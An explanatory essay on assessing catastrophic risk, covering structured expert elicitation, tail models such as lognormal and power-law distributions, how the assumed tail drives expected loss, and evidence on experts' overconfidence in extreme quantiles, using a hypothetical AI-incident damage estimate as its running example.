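# Judging the tails of catastrophic risk: expert elicitation, tail models and AI risk assessment

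## What a tail is and how experts are asked about it

Catastrophic risk assessment deals with unlikely but very large losses, such as those from a reactor accident, a pandemic, a flood that overtops every defence, or an AI system that does enormous damage. Records of such events are short or empty, so assessors turn to experts, and they tend to need them most for outcomes that no expert has seen. The work combines mathematics that describes losses of every size at once with elicitation, which is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantiles from experts.

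### Describing a loss that has not happened yet

An expert can't say exactly how many dollars of damage a serious incident caused by an AI system would do, but can spread probability over the possible amounts. That spread is a loss distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that the expert puts the median at $1 billion and the 95th percentile at $10 billion. Both figures are quantiles (or percentiles), values that the damage stays below with a stated probability. This expert thinks the damage is as likely to fall above $1 billion as below it, and 95% likely to stay below $10 billion. Both figures are conditional on a serious incident having happened, so they don't measure how often incidents happen.

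The same two answers can be restated as exceedance probabilities, which are the chances that a loss is larger than a given amount. The chance is 50% for $1 billion and 5% for $10 billion. Plotting this chance against every size of loss gives the exceedance curve. The National Academies' *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), a review of a nuclear waste repository, calls it the risk curve and describes plots with both axes on a logarithmic scale, which keeps very small probabilities readable.

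The tail is the part of the distribution beyond a high quantile, here the losses above $10 billion. The expert's answers determine where the tail starts and how much probability it holds (5%), but not how that 5% is distributed between $10 billion and the worst case, whatever that is.

The last 5% matters because it can contribute much of the expected loss, which is the average of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability. *Risk Curve*, a chapter of TU Delft's online engineering textbook, gives a toy example. In any year a system may have an accident that kills 10 people, with probability 1 in 100, or one that kills 100 people, with probability 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is 10 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.2 deaths a year, and half of it comes from the accident that is ten times rarer.

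The area under the exceedance curve is the same number. The chance of any deaths at all is 0.011, and the curve stays at that height up to 10 deaths; it then drops to 0.001 and stays there up to 100. The area is 0.011 × 10 + 0.001 × 90 = 0.2. For a loss L that cannot be negative, the general formula is

expected loss = ∫ P(L > x) dx, taken from zero to infinity.

UNDRR, the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines average annual losses from disasters this way. The integral has no natural upper limit, so even a very thin part of the curve can add a lot if it extends far enough to the right.

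Some engineers define risk as expected loss, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives probability times consequence as an often-used definition. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence, and added up the likelihoods to get a curve. Their definition is more useful here because two hazards can have the same expected loss but very different tails.

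### How large, and whether

Experts answer a question about a quantity, such as how much damage an incident will do, with several quantiles. If the question is whether such an incident will happen before 2035, they give a single probability, because it either happens or it doesn't. An assessment of AI risk will often need both kinds of answer, because the expected loss over the period depends on how probable an incident is and how much damage it does.

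A facilitator can also name a threshold and ask how likely the quantity is to exceed it. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols for Healthcare Decision Making*, distinguish fixed interval methods, in which the expert gives probabilities for set ranges, from variable interval methods, in which the expert gives values for set probabilities. A 5% chance of damage above $10 billion is equivalent to a 95th percentile of $10 billion, but in practice the two ways of asking may give different results. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, warns that a number in the question can act as an anchor and pull the answer towards it.

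Experts asked for the probability of a one-off event often want to give a range, such as "3%, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 10%". Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, point out that such bounds can be criticised as having no operational meaning, because whether or not the event happens, the outcome can't show that the "true" probability lay outside the range. They would still ask for the bounds, since thinking about extremes may improve the best guess, but would use only the best guess in the calculation. They acknowledge that this is a sensible intuition that has not been tested enough.

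Both kinds of question involve two sources of uncertainty, chance variation and lack of knowledge. Incidents vary in size by chance, so even someone with a perfect record of ten thousand of them could not tell whether the next would be small or huge. No such record exists, so nobody knows the long-run pattern either. More data would reduce this lack of knowledge but not the chance variation.

An expert might believe that one serious incident in a hundred causes more than $50 billion of damage, but acknowledge that the true rate could be one in twenty or one in a thousand. The rate is a relative frequency, and the range around it expresses the expert's degree of belief about that frequency. The range is meaningful because a long enough record would show the true rate. Hanea and colleagues recommend treating such a rate as an uncertain quantity and asking experts for its percentiles.

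When an expert gives only a 95th percentile for the next incident, that number combines the variation between incidents with the expert's own uncertainty, and no one can separate the two afterwards. A wide tail may mean that incidents vary widely, or only that the expert knows little about them. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this mixture, writing that risk depends on "what you know and what you do not know".

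### An elicitation from start to finish

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, use "elicitation" to mean a formal, documented procedure, as opposed to asking one person for a best guess or informally polling colleagues. An analyst designs the questions and processes the answers, and a facilitator runs the sessions. Panels are small, and current advice is to use four to ten experts, according to Hanea and colleagues.

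O'Hagan describes an elicitation workshop he facilitated in July 2014 for a project that advised the UK Department of Health on demand for health services. The project needed an estimate of the number of long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, among people aged 85 and over in 2035. That number can be calculated from the rate per thousand people in 2012, the percentage change in that rate by 2035, and the size of the age group in 2035. Good data or projections existed for the 2012 rate and the population, so O'Hagan asked the five experts to judge only the change in the rate. Much of the skill in framing a question lies in finding the part that needs judgement and defining it so precisely that everyone reads it the same way.

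The experts spent the morning on training, a practice run and a review of the evidence dossier, a file of everything relevant that keeps them from relying on whichever study they happen to remember. After lunch, each expert privately wrote down the lowest and highest plausible values. In this procedure, the facilitator challenges those bounds by asking experts to imagine a report that the true value is just outside their range. If an expert would believe the report, the range is too narrow. Each expert then gave a median and two quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely parts.

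Other facilitators usually ask for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and sometimes the 25th and 75th as well. O'Hagan distrusts answers for the 5th and 95th, arguing that people give much the same bound whether they are asked to be 95% confident or nearly certain.

The facilitator then revealed the five sets of answers, which differed widely, and the experts argued about why. In the last round, they agreed on what a rational impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion might reasonably believe. The facilitator also changed the format, naming three values and asking for a probability at each, so that the group would think afresh and not negotiate a compromise median. The group gave a probability of 0.2 to a change above 4%.

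The last step was to fit a curve to the group's judgements. O'Hagan tried a Student-t distribution, a symmetric bell shape with thicker tails than the normal curve, but dropped it because the judgements were lopsided. A lognormal curve (one in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve), shifted to start at −2%, fitted better, but it made a fall of more than 2% impossible. The facilitator pointed this out, and the experts accepted it.

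That workshop followed the Sheffield framework, SHELF, in which experts judge privately, discuss, and then agree on one distribution. Three other procedures are also common. In Delphi, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The version that the European Food Safety Authority adapted for uncertain quantities ends by averaging the final distributions. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) has two private rounds with a facilitated discussion in between. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up misreadings and share evidence, and that a formula combines the experts' answers.

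Cooke's Classical Model also combines the experts' answers by formula, but it gives more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and informative on calibration questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or soon will. Colson and Cooke illustrate the scoring with an expert who states 90% ranges for ten quantities. If perfectly calibrated, this expert would miss one on average, three or more 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time.

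Nobody knows which elicitation protocol works best. O'Hagan notes that a proper trial would need to randomly assign many genuine experts to different protocols and ask them many questions with checkable answers. Hanea and colleagues knew of no comparison with enough statistical power to settle the question.

### Above the 95th percentile

Experts rarely give judgments about the tail itself. The highest percentile they are normally asked for is the 95th, and in a SHELF exercise it is often the 75th. SHELF experts also state an upper plausible bound, but O'Hagan explains that it serves to widen their thinking. Analysts don't use it to fit the curve, except sometimes as a hard limit when the curve is bounded. The probabilities beyond the highest elicited percentile come from the curve the analyst chooses.

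*Getting Started with SHELF* (Oakley, 2021), a guide to the framework's software, shows with an example how much this leaves undetermined. Two experts agree on quartiles of 25%, 30% and 40% for a candidate's share of the vote, and the software fits a range of standard curves to those three judgements.

| Fitted curve | Probability of a share up to 40% (experts: 0.75) | Implied 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
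| Beta | 0.770 | 51.2% |
| Lognormal | 0.767 | 55.3% |
| Log Student-t | 0.768 | 64.1% |
| Histogram (flat between the stated points) | 0.750 | 88% |

The three smooth curves are almost identical at the 40% mark but 13 points apart at the 95th percentile. The histogram, which reproduces the experts' answers exactly, is even further out at that percentile. The log Student-t fits best overall. Oakley suggests that the beta may do instead because it stays between 0 and 100%, but that reason doesn't apply to dollar damage, which has no upper limit.

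There is little written guidance on how to fit distributions to experts' answers. Soares and colleagues compared five protocols and recorded "no guidance" on this for SHELF, Delphi, IDEA and the Classical Model, though they noted that SHELF's software does the fitting. Hemming and colleagues say that no one has yet done the testing needed for a standard way to fit distributions to IDEA answers.

In IDEA, experts choose their own confidence level for a range, and the analyst then rescales every range linearly to a common level, often 90%. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of $1 billion and an upper bound of $8 billion, with 70% confidence in the range. The rescaled upper bound is 1 + (8 − 1) × 90/70 = $10 billion. If the analyst instead treats the best guess as a median and the range as a central one, and fits a lognormal curve to the same answers, the upper bound is about $27 billion.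 Hemming and colleagues use linear rescaling mainly so that experts can compare their answers, and found that fitted curves made little difference to the discussions. For a quantity as skewed as catastrophic damage, however, linear rescaling makes a strong and easily missed assumption about the tail.

The Classical Model has a default of its own, and a blunt one. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, object that a fitted curve such as the lognormal adds information that the experts may not hold. The usual practice is therefore to add as little as possible. The analyst takes the lowest 5th percentile L and the highest 95th percentile U that any expert gave, and ends the distribution at

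U* = U + k(U − L), where k is usually 10%.

The top 5% of each expert's probability is then spread evenly between that expert's 95th percentile and U*. Cutting the distribution off at U* does little harm when scoring experts because, as Colson and Cooke note, the informativeness score is barely sensitive to tails.

This cut-off is drastic for a catastrophe. If the lone expert in the AI example gives a 5th percentile of $0.1 billion, the distribution ends at 10 + 0.1 × 9.9, or about $11 billion, and any larger loss has zero probability. On a panel, one expert who gave higher losses would extend every expert's tail. Analysts switch to a logarithmic scale when the answers span more than four orders of magnitude, but these span only two, and even on that scale the cut-off would be about $16 billion.

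A lognormal curve with the same median and 95th percentile gives a 4% chance of damage above $11 billion, a 1% chance above $26 billion, and a 0.05% chance above $100 billion. The expected loss depends on these probabilities, but the expert didn't estimate any of them.

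## How the shape of the tail sets the expected loss

The expert in the AI example gives a 5% probability that losses exceed $10 billion but does not say how that probability is spread over larger losses. The analyst fills this in with a tail model, the mathematical form assumed for the distribution beyond the points that experts or data supply. Tail models differ mainly in how fast the exceedance probability falls as losses grow.

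### How fast the probability falls

In a thin tail, the probability falls at least as fast as an exponential curve,

P(L > x) = e^(−x/β),

where β is a scale in dollars. Adding a fixed amount to the loss always cuts the probability by the same factor. If the chance of a larger loss halves between $10 billion and $12 billion, it halves again by $14 billion. By $100 billion it has halved 45 times and is 35 trillion times smaller than it was at $10 billion. An analyst who assumes this tail is in effect assuming that no incident will ever be ten times worse than the 95th percentile.

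A power-law tail has the form

P(L > x) = p × (q/x)^α, for x above q,

where q is a threshold, p is the probability of exceeding it, and α is the tail index. In the AI example q is $10 billion and p is 0.05. Here it is ratios that matter. Doubling the loss multiplies the probability by 2^(−α), wherever the doubling starts. With α = 1, the chance of a larger loss halves between $10 billion and $20 billion, and at $100 billion it is still a tenth of what it was at $10 billion. With both axes on a logarithmic scale, the exceedance curve is a straight line with slope −α, so a smaller α means a flatter line and a heavier tail. A distribution that follows this formula over its whole range is called a Pareto distribution.

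The lognormal lies between the two. Its exceedance probability is

P(L > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. With losses in billions of dollars, the expert's two answers fix μ = ln 1 = 0 and σ = ln 10/1.645 = 1.40. This is a heavy tail, since it falls more slowly than any exponential, but on logarithmic axes it bends downwards. Near $10 billion it falls like a power law with an α of about 1.5. By $100 billion the equivalent α is about 2.5, and by $1 trillion it is about 3.7.

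The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, cited in Chen and Wang (2024), *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, gives a theoretical reason to take power laws seriously. For a large class of distributions, as a threshold rises, the distribution of the amount by which losses exceed it approaches a generalised Pareto distribution with shape parameter ξ. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ; if ξ is zero, it is exponential; and if ξ is negative, losses have a finite maximum. The theorem doesn't give the value of ξ or how high the threshold must be for the approximation to be good. The lognormal's excesses, for example, eventually approach the exponential case but are still far from it at a threshold of $1 trillion.

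### The average loss beyond a threshold

The expected loss is the area under the exceedance curve, and the same rule gives the average of the losses beyond q. Among those losses, the share larger than x is (q/x)^α. The curve for them therefore stays at 1 up to q and declines after that, and for α above 1 the area is

mean beyond q = q + ∫ (q/x)^α dx = q + q/(α − 1) = qα/(α − 1),

with the integral running from q to infinity. So the average loss beyond the threshold is a fixed multiple of the threshold: twice as large when α is 2, three times when α is 1.5, eleven times when α is 1.1, and 101 times when α is 1.01. In an exponential tail, by contrast, the average is q + β, which is the threshold plus a constant.

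The formula fails at α = 1, where the mean becomes infinite. If the integral stops at some large loss H, it equals q × ln(H/q), so every tenfold range of losses adds the same amount, about 2.3q, and there are infinitely many such ranges. With α = 0.7, the mean is also infinite, because losses grow faster than they become rare. Each tenfold range adds about twice as much as the one before it.

Published estimates of α are often this low. Chen and Wang list studies that put it at 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, around 0.7 for some windstorm losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents. One analysis of banks' operational losses, which include fraud and system failures, found an α below 1 in six of eight business lines, though significantly so in only two. Estimates for cyber losses, probably the closest to AI damage on the list, are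 0.6 to 0.7. Estimating α from a short record is difficult, so the individual figures are uncertain, but together they make it hard to rule out a value near or below 1 in advance.

### One pair of answers, six expected losses

Keeping the lognormal curve below the 95th percentile and changing only what lies above it isolates the effect of the tail. Losses below that point contribute e^(σ²/2) × Φ(1.645 − σ) = 2.664 × 0.597, or $1.59 billion, to the expected loss. Losses above it contribute 5% of the average loss beyond $10 billion. If the tail is Pareto with α = 1.5, that average is $30 billion, and the expected loss is 1.59 + 0.05 × 30 = $3.09 billion.

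| Tail beyond $10bn | Average loss beyond $10bn | Expected loss | 99.9th percentile | Chance of more than $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, cut off at $11bn | $10.5bn | $2.1bn | $11bn | none |
| Lognormal | $21bn | $2.7bn | $76bn | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Power law, α = 2 | $20bn | $2.6bn | $71bn | 1 in 200,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | $30bn | $3.1bn | $140bn | 1 in 20,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | $110bn | $7.1bn | $350bn | 1 in 3,200 |
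| Power law, α = 0.7, capped at $100 trillion | $505bn | $27bn | $2,700bn | 1 in 500 |

Every row has a median of $1 billion and a 95th percentile of $10 billion. Even if the expert's two answers were exactly right, the expected loss could still be $2.1 billion or $27 billion. The worst 5% of outcomes account for a quarter of the expected loss in the top row, 40% under the lognormal, 78% when α is 1.1, and 94% in the bottom row.

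The lognormal and the power law with α = 2 give nearly the same results on most of these measures. Their means differ by 3% and their 99.9th percentiles by 7%, and both give a 0.05% chance of damage above $100 billion. But the power law makes a loss above $1 trillion about 12 times as likely as the lognormal does, and a loss above $10 trillion about 2,000 times as likely. The choice between them therefore hardly affects the estimated average cost of an incident, but it greatly changes the estimated chance of a loss that a society could not recover from.

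The expected loss is most sensitive to α when α is close to 1. Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.1 more than doubles the expected loss but raises the 99th percentile only from $29 billion to $43 billion. When α is 1.1, half of the tail's contribution to the expected loss comes from losses above $10 trillion, which occur in about one incident in 41,000. The expected loss is still finite, but it depends largely on events that no one has experienced.

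### Real losses have a ceiling

One objection is that an infinite mean must be an artefact of the formula, because real losses have an upper limit. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) agree in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. A firm can't lose more than its capitalisation, a war can't kill more people than there are, and the available energy limits the harm an earthquake can do. Any quantity with an upper limit has a finite mean, and they call it a mistake to treat such a quantity as a true power law.

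Sometimes a ceiling is enough to solve the problem of an infinite mean. Chen and Wang discuss the St Petersburg lottery, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. Each possible n adds exactly $1 to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. If the bank has only $1 million, the expected payoff is about $21, and if it has $100 trillion, the expected payoff is still only about $47. The lottery has an α of 1, and at that value the mean grows so slowly with the ceiling that a rough guess at the ceiling is enough to estimate it.

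With α = 0.7, a rough guess at the ceiling is not good enough, because each tenfold increase in the ceiling roughly doubles the expected loss. In the AI example, the expected loss is $7.1 billion with a ceiling of $1 trillion, $14 billion with $10 trillion, $27 billion with $100 trillion, and $53 billion with $1,000 trillion. The first of these equals the expected loss under an uncapped power law with α = 1.1. The right ceiling is not obvious. $100 trillion is somewhat less than a year of world output, but a disaster could destroy capital that took decades to build, or depress output for many years. The ceiling also matters for some tails with finite means. When α is 1.1, a ceiling of $100 trillion lowers the expected loss from $7.1 billion to $5.1 billion.

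The result also depends on how the analyst imposes the ceiling. The figures above treat every loss that the power law places above the ceiling as equal to the ceiling. With a ceiling of $100 trillion, these losses have a probability of about 1 in 13,000 and contribute $8 billion of the $27 billion. The analyst could instead remove all losses above the ceiling and scale up the rest of the tail so that its total probability is still 5%, which gives $19 billion.

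Taleb and Cirillo object to both methods because they leave an abrupt cliff in the distribution. They convert the bounded loss Y into an unbounded one,

Z = q − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − q)),

where H is the ceiling. For losses far below H, Z and Y are nearly equal. Close to H, Z stretches out towards infinity. The analyst fits a power law to Z, where it is legitimate, and then converts back to get the mean of Y. With the same α and the same ceiling, this gives $24 billion.

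Past losses rarely help to locate the maximum possible loss, H. As Taleb and Cirillo point out, bounded and unbounded tails are practically indistinguishable until losses come close to H, and by assumption almost none do. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) describes the same problem for pandemic deaths, where the data look like draws from a distribution with an infinite mean even though the size of the human population limits how many people can die.

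Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models, arguing that they often fit the observed losses better and that a finite sample average doesn't rule them out, because every sample has one. Chen and Wang also warn that bounding the tail, or replacing its far end with a lighter one, may give "varying or even misleading results". The calculations above support the warning about varying results.

The objection is right that the expected loss is finite, but the tail can still be dangerous. The objection is strongest when the ceiling on losses is known and low. If an insurance policy capped the payout for an AI incident at $50 billion, the insurer's expected loss would be $2.5 billion with α = 2 and $3.1 billion with α = 0.7, a modest difference. Taleb and Cirillo note that even then, a reinsurer may hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk, so its total exposure is much larger than any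 one cap. For damage to society as a whole, the ceiling is high and uncertain, and with α below 1 the expected loss depends mostly on where the analyst sets that ceiling.

### Averages that do not settle

Averaging past losses instead of modelling the tail can give an unreliable estimate of the expected loss, because the average may not settle as more losses are added. Cooke (2025) demonstrates this in *Wisdom or Madness* with 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1. He plots their running average (the average of the first two, then the first three, and so on), and it settles quickly. He then replaces each number with its reciprocal, so that 0.1 becomes 10, and plots the running average again. This time it doesn't settle, because numbers very close to zero keep turning up and their reciprocals outweigh everything before them. When he repeats the exercise with fresh samples, the plots look quite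 different from one another.

The reciprocals have an α of exactly 1. Cooke finds the same failure to settle in the damage from US natural disasters that cost more than $10 million and in 10,189 percentage errors from expert forecasts. In his view, the largest values are characteristic of the whole distribution, though deleting them as outliers makes such data look well behaved.

Averages of a fat-tailed quantity converge whenever its mean is finite, but they can do so extremely slowly. Cooke writes as though they never converge for any fat-tailed quantity, which is too strong. Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many observations when the tail is thin, eight times as many for a power law with α = 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many when α is 1.1.

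The errors also tend to be underestimates. Suppose AI damage follows the α = 1.1 row of the table, and someone has a complete record of 1,000 incidents. There is a 98% chance that the record contains no loss above $10 trillion, although such losses supply half of the tail's contribution. Records without such a loss average about $4.3 billion per incident, while the true mean is $7.1 billion. Most people who relied on their record's average would therefore underestimate the risk, and a few would greatly overestimate it.

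According to *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017), an analyst with N observations and a Pareto model can't in general reliably estimate the average loss in the worst fraction of cases once that fraction is smaller than roughly c/N, where c is a constant. The paper describes this limit as a best case. An analyst can calculate the mean from an estimate of α, but when α is near 1, a small error in α produces a very large error in the mean.

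### How elicitation statisticians choose the curve

When there is no record, the tail comes from whatever curve the analyst fits to the experts' answers. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) reports that analysts have largely settled on choosing the parameters that minimise the squared gaps between the elicited and fitted cumulative probabilities. This is sensible for the middle of a distribution, but the fit barely responds to differences in the tail. The chances of a loss above $1 trillion under the lognormal and under the power law with α = 0.7 differ by a factor of about 5,000, but the two cumulative probabilities at that point differ by only 0.002. Least squares would give that difference almost no weight, even if an expert gave a judgement there.

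Gosling (2018), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, shows that distributions with very different tails can fit the same expert judgements. He imagines an expert whose beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and who reports her median, quartiles, and 10th and 90th percentiles. Because no one can report these exactly, he allows her probabilities to be off by 0.025 and her values by 0.05. Within those margins, a Cauchy distribution also fits all five judgements. The Cauchy is bell-shaped and has power-law tails with an α of 1, so it has no mean. A Cauchy that stays within the margins has a 99.9th percentile of about 170, compared with 3.1 for the expert's normal distribution.

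Gosling advises checking how sensitive the results are to the possible tail behaviours and showing the expert what the fitted curve implies. He accepts that the tail often makes little difference. He is mainly concerned with Bayesian analysis, in which data revise the elicited curve and plentiful data can outweigh a poor choice of tail. He makes exceptions for cases where there are no data or the data are far from what the expert expected, and catastrophic risk is usually one of these cases.

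Standard software makes it easy to choose a very heavy tail without noticing. The log Student-t, one of the curves that Oakley's SHELF package fits when the user sets a lower limit, has an infinite mean. With the package's default of three degrees of freedom, a log Student-t with a median of $1 billion and a 95th percentile of $10 billion has a 99.9th percentile of about $22 trillion, compared with $76 billion for a lognormal with the same median and 95th percentile.

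As a safeguard, SHELF requires the experts to approve the final curve. This catches visible faults, such as the symmetric curve that O'Hagan rejected in the workshop he describes in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, but it is a weaker check on the far tail. To approve a 99.9th percentile of $76 billion over one of $22 trillion, the experts need a view about that percentile, which is the kind of judgement SHELF avoids.

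Users of the Classical Model prefer to assume as little as possible between and beyond the elicited points, and some evidence supports their caution. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) took studies in which experts had given five percentiles, removed the 25th and 75th, and tried to recover them from the other three. They tried both the Classical Model's flat segments and the metalog, a smooth and very flexible curve. Neither recovered the missing answers well, and the metalog did slightly worse. They concluded that an analyst who wants to represent an expert's distribution more accurately should ask for more percentiles. The test covered only gaps between known points. Beyond the 95th percentile there is a known point on only one side, so the data constrain a fitted curve even less.

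Another approach uses curves that match the elicited percentiles exactly and differ only in how heavy their tails are. *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin, 2025) reviews several such families. One of them, the generalised Myerson distribution, takes three percentiles and a "kernel", a standard curve that the formula stretches to fit them. The table shows it fitted to the AI example, with a 5th percentile of $0.1 billion added to the expert's two answers.

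| Kernel | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (gives the lognormal) | $26bn | $76bn | $2.7bn |
| Logistic | $36bn | $220bn | $3.9bn |
| Hyperbolic secant | $43bn | $350bn | $6.8bn |

In this example, both alternatives to the normal version have power-law tails. The logistic version has an α of about 1.3 and raises the expected loss by nearly half, while the hyperbolic secant version has an α of about 1.1 and raises it by a factor of 2.5. Perepolkin and colleagues describe the logistic version's tails as "slightly heavier" than the normal version's, which is fair for the quantiles analysts usually look at but understates the effect on the expected loss.

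They advise asking the expert for one more percentile outside the original three, and switching to a heavier-tailed curve if the answer is more extreme than the fitted curve implies. In this example, an analyst who asked for the 99th percentile would need the expert to distinguish reliably between $26 billion and $43 billion.

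## How well people judge extreme quantiles

An analyst choosing between $26 billion and $43 billion for the 99th percentile in the AI example needs an expert whose extreme percentiles are about right. A single answer isn't enough to check this, because a loss can exceed even a correct 99th percentile. Researchers therefore ask people many questions with known answers and count how often the truth falls outside the range they give. If the range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile, the truth should fall outside it 2% of the time.

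### Ranges that miss too often

The modern experiments began with a 1969 draft, now available as Alpert and Raiffa (2013), *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. The participants were students on Harvard Business School courses who knew the basics of decision analysis. They all gave a median, two quartiles and two extreme values for each uncertain quantity, but groups were given different definitions of "extreme". Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) tabulate the results in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research. The truth fell outside the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile 46% of the time. In the group that gave the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles, it fell outside the range 40% of the time, when the correct figure was 0.2%. It fell outside 47% of the time for students who gave "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values, and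 38% of the time for those who gave "astonishingly" low and high ones.

The wording of the question hardly mattered, then, because the students seem to have had one rough idea of an extreme value and given it regardless of the probability they were asked for. This fits O'Hagan's suspicion about 95th percentiles. If the true values they missed were split evenly above and below their ranges, the value they called the 99.9th percentile was about the 80th.

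Feedback reduced people's overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. Three more groups answered ten questions, received a report on their results, were urged to spread their extreme values, and then answered ten new questions. In two of the groups, the share of true values falling outside the 1st-to-99th percentile range dropped from 39% to 23%, and in the third it dropped from 21% to 9%, still well above the 2% expected with good calibration.

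The quartiles were too close together as well. Before training, the middle 50% ranges of those first two groups contained the true value only 33% of the time. For a few students, Alpert and Raiffa fitted a beta curve to the quartiles and took the extreme percentiles from the curve instead of using the students' own. Surprises were just as frequent. This matters for methods such as SHELF, because if the quartiles are too close together, a curve fitted to them will be too narrow as well. Asking people to check their quartiles may not help. When Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to make sure that half the probability lay between their quartiles, most of those who made a change narrowed the range.

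### Experts and novices

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that when studies ask people for ranges they are 90% sure contain the truth, the ranges typically contain it about half the time. The researchers asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals the same 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. On questions about percentages, experts' 90% ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. On questions about quantities with no upper limit, the figures were 43% and 36%.

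The experts did know more, and the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth. But on the percentage questions they also gave narrower ranges, which cancelled out most of the gain. Another group of students, whom McKenzie and colleagues asked to predict the results on those questions, expected the experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time. Someone who hires an expert can therefore expect a better central estimate, but not a more reliable 95th percentile. However, the questions tested general knowledge of a field, not judgements that the participants made for a living. Currency forecasting is closer to such professional judgement, and McKenzie and colleagues cite a study in which 40–56% of the 90% ranges given by experts and novices alike contained the exchange rate.

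Overprecision of this size would greatly raise the expected loss in the AI example. Suppose the expert has the median right, but such ranges contain the true value only half the time, with misses split evenly above and below. Damage then exceeds $10 billion in 25% of incidents, not 5%. If losses beyond $10 billion still average $21 billion, as they do under the lognormal, their contribution to the expected loss rises from about $1 billion to about $5 billion. If the analyst instead refits the lognormal with $10 billion as the 75th percentile, the 95th percentile becomes about $275 billion and the expected loss about $340 billion. These figures are only illustrative, because hit rates on general-knowledge questions don't carry over directly to AI damage. But they show that an error in the expert's answers can distort the expected loss more than a poor choice of tail model.

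Lichtenstein and colleagues had a similar worry about the Rasmussen report of 1974, a study of nuclear reactor safety. The report used lognormal failure rates with set 5th and 95th percentiles at each level of its analysis, so if all of these distributions are too narrow, the errors compound.

### The record of professional panels

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) compiles 49 studies that used the Classical Model after 2006, on subjects including volcanic hazards, ice sheets and food prices after Brexit. The 516 experts answered calibration questions from their own fields, and only 133 (26%) passed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. Colson and Cooke had similarly found that fewer than a third of the experts in the first 33 of these studies were statistically accurate.

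The test treats each expert as a hypothesis. An expert who gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divides the possible answers into four bins, which should catch the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. As Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains, the analyst compares these expected shares p with the shares s actually observed over N questions, using the statistic

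2N × Σ s ln(s/p).

If the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, this roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with three degrees of freedom when there are four bins. The expert's score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. The table gives this score for some possible results on ten questions.

| Truths below 5th / 5th to 50th / 50th to 95th / above 95th | Score | Passes at 5%? |
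|---|---|---|
| 0 / 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.55 | yes |
| 2 / 3 / 3 / 2 | 0.10 | yes |
| 0 / 4 / 3 / 3 | 0.06 | yes |
| 2 / 3 / 2 / 3 | 0.01 | no |

With ten questions, an expert can pass the test even if the truth lies above their 95th percentile three times, which is six times as often as it should. An expert can also pass when four of the ten true values fall outside their 90% ranges, two above and two below, although a perfectly calibrated expert would miss four or more only 1.3% of the time. Cooke notes that with ten questions, an average of only 0.5 true values should fall below the 5th percentile and 0.5 above the 95th, so the test can detect only large differences between experts.

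This makes the failure of three in four experts look worse, though not all of them failed because of narrow ranges. Experts can also fail by giving medians that are consistently too high or too low. The test is also stricter in studies with more questions, and the count of 133 is not adjusted for this. An expert who repeated the result in the table's second row over twenty questions would score 0.006.

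The best and worst expert scores in a study are generally at least four orders of magnitude apart, and most panels have one or two experts who pass. To test whether these differences were luck, Cooke and colleagues built 1,000 scrambled panels for each study by randomly dealing the experts' answers out among imaginary experts. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average accuracy should beat that of 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts really are better at this than others, although Cooke and colleagues' figures suggest that about a fifth of the panels may have no real differences to find.

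Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, estimated the errors in experts' upper and lower percentiles separately, so that the two could be compared, which a pass or a fail doesn't allow. They used data from a study of the danger that space debris poses to crewed spacecraft, in which seven experts had judged how many radar-tracked objects went into orbit in each of 26 years. After the medians were corrected, a typical expert's 5th percentile needed to be about twice as far below the median, and the 95th about five times as far above it.

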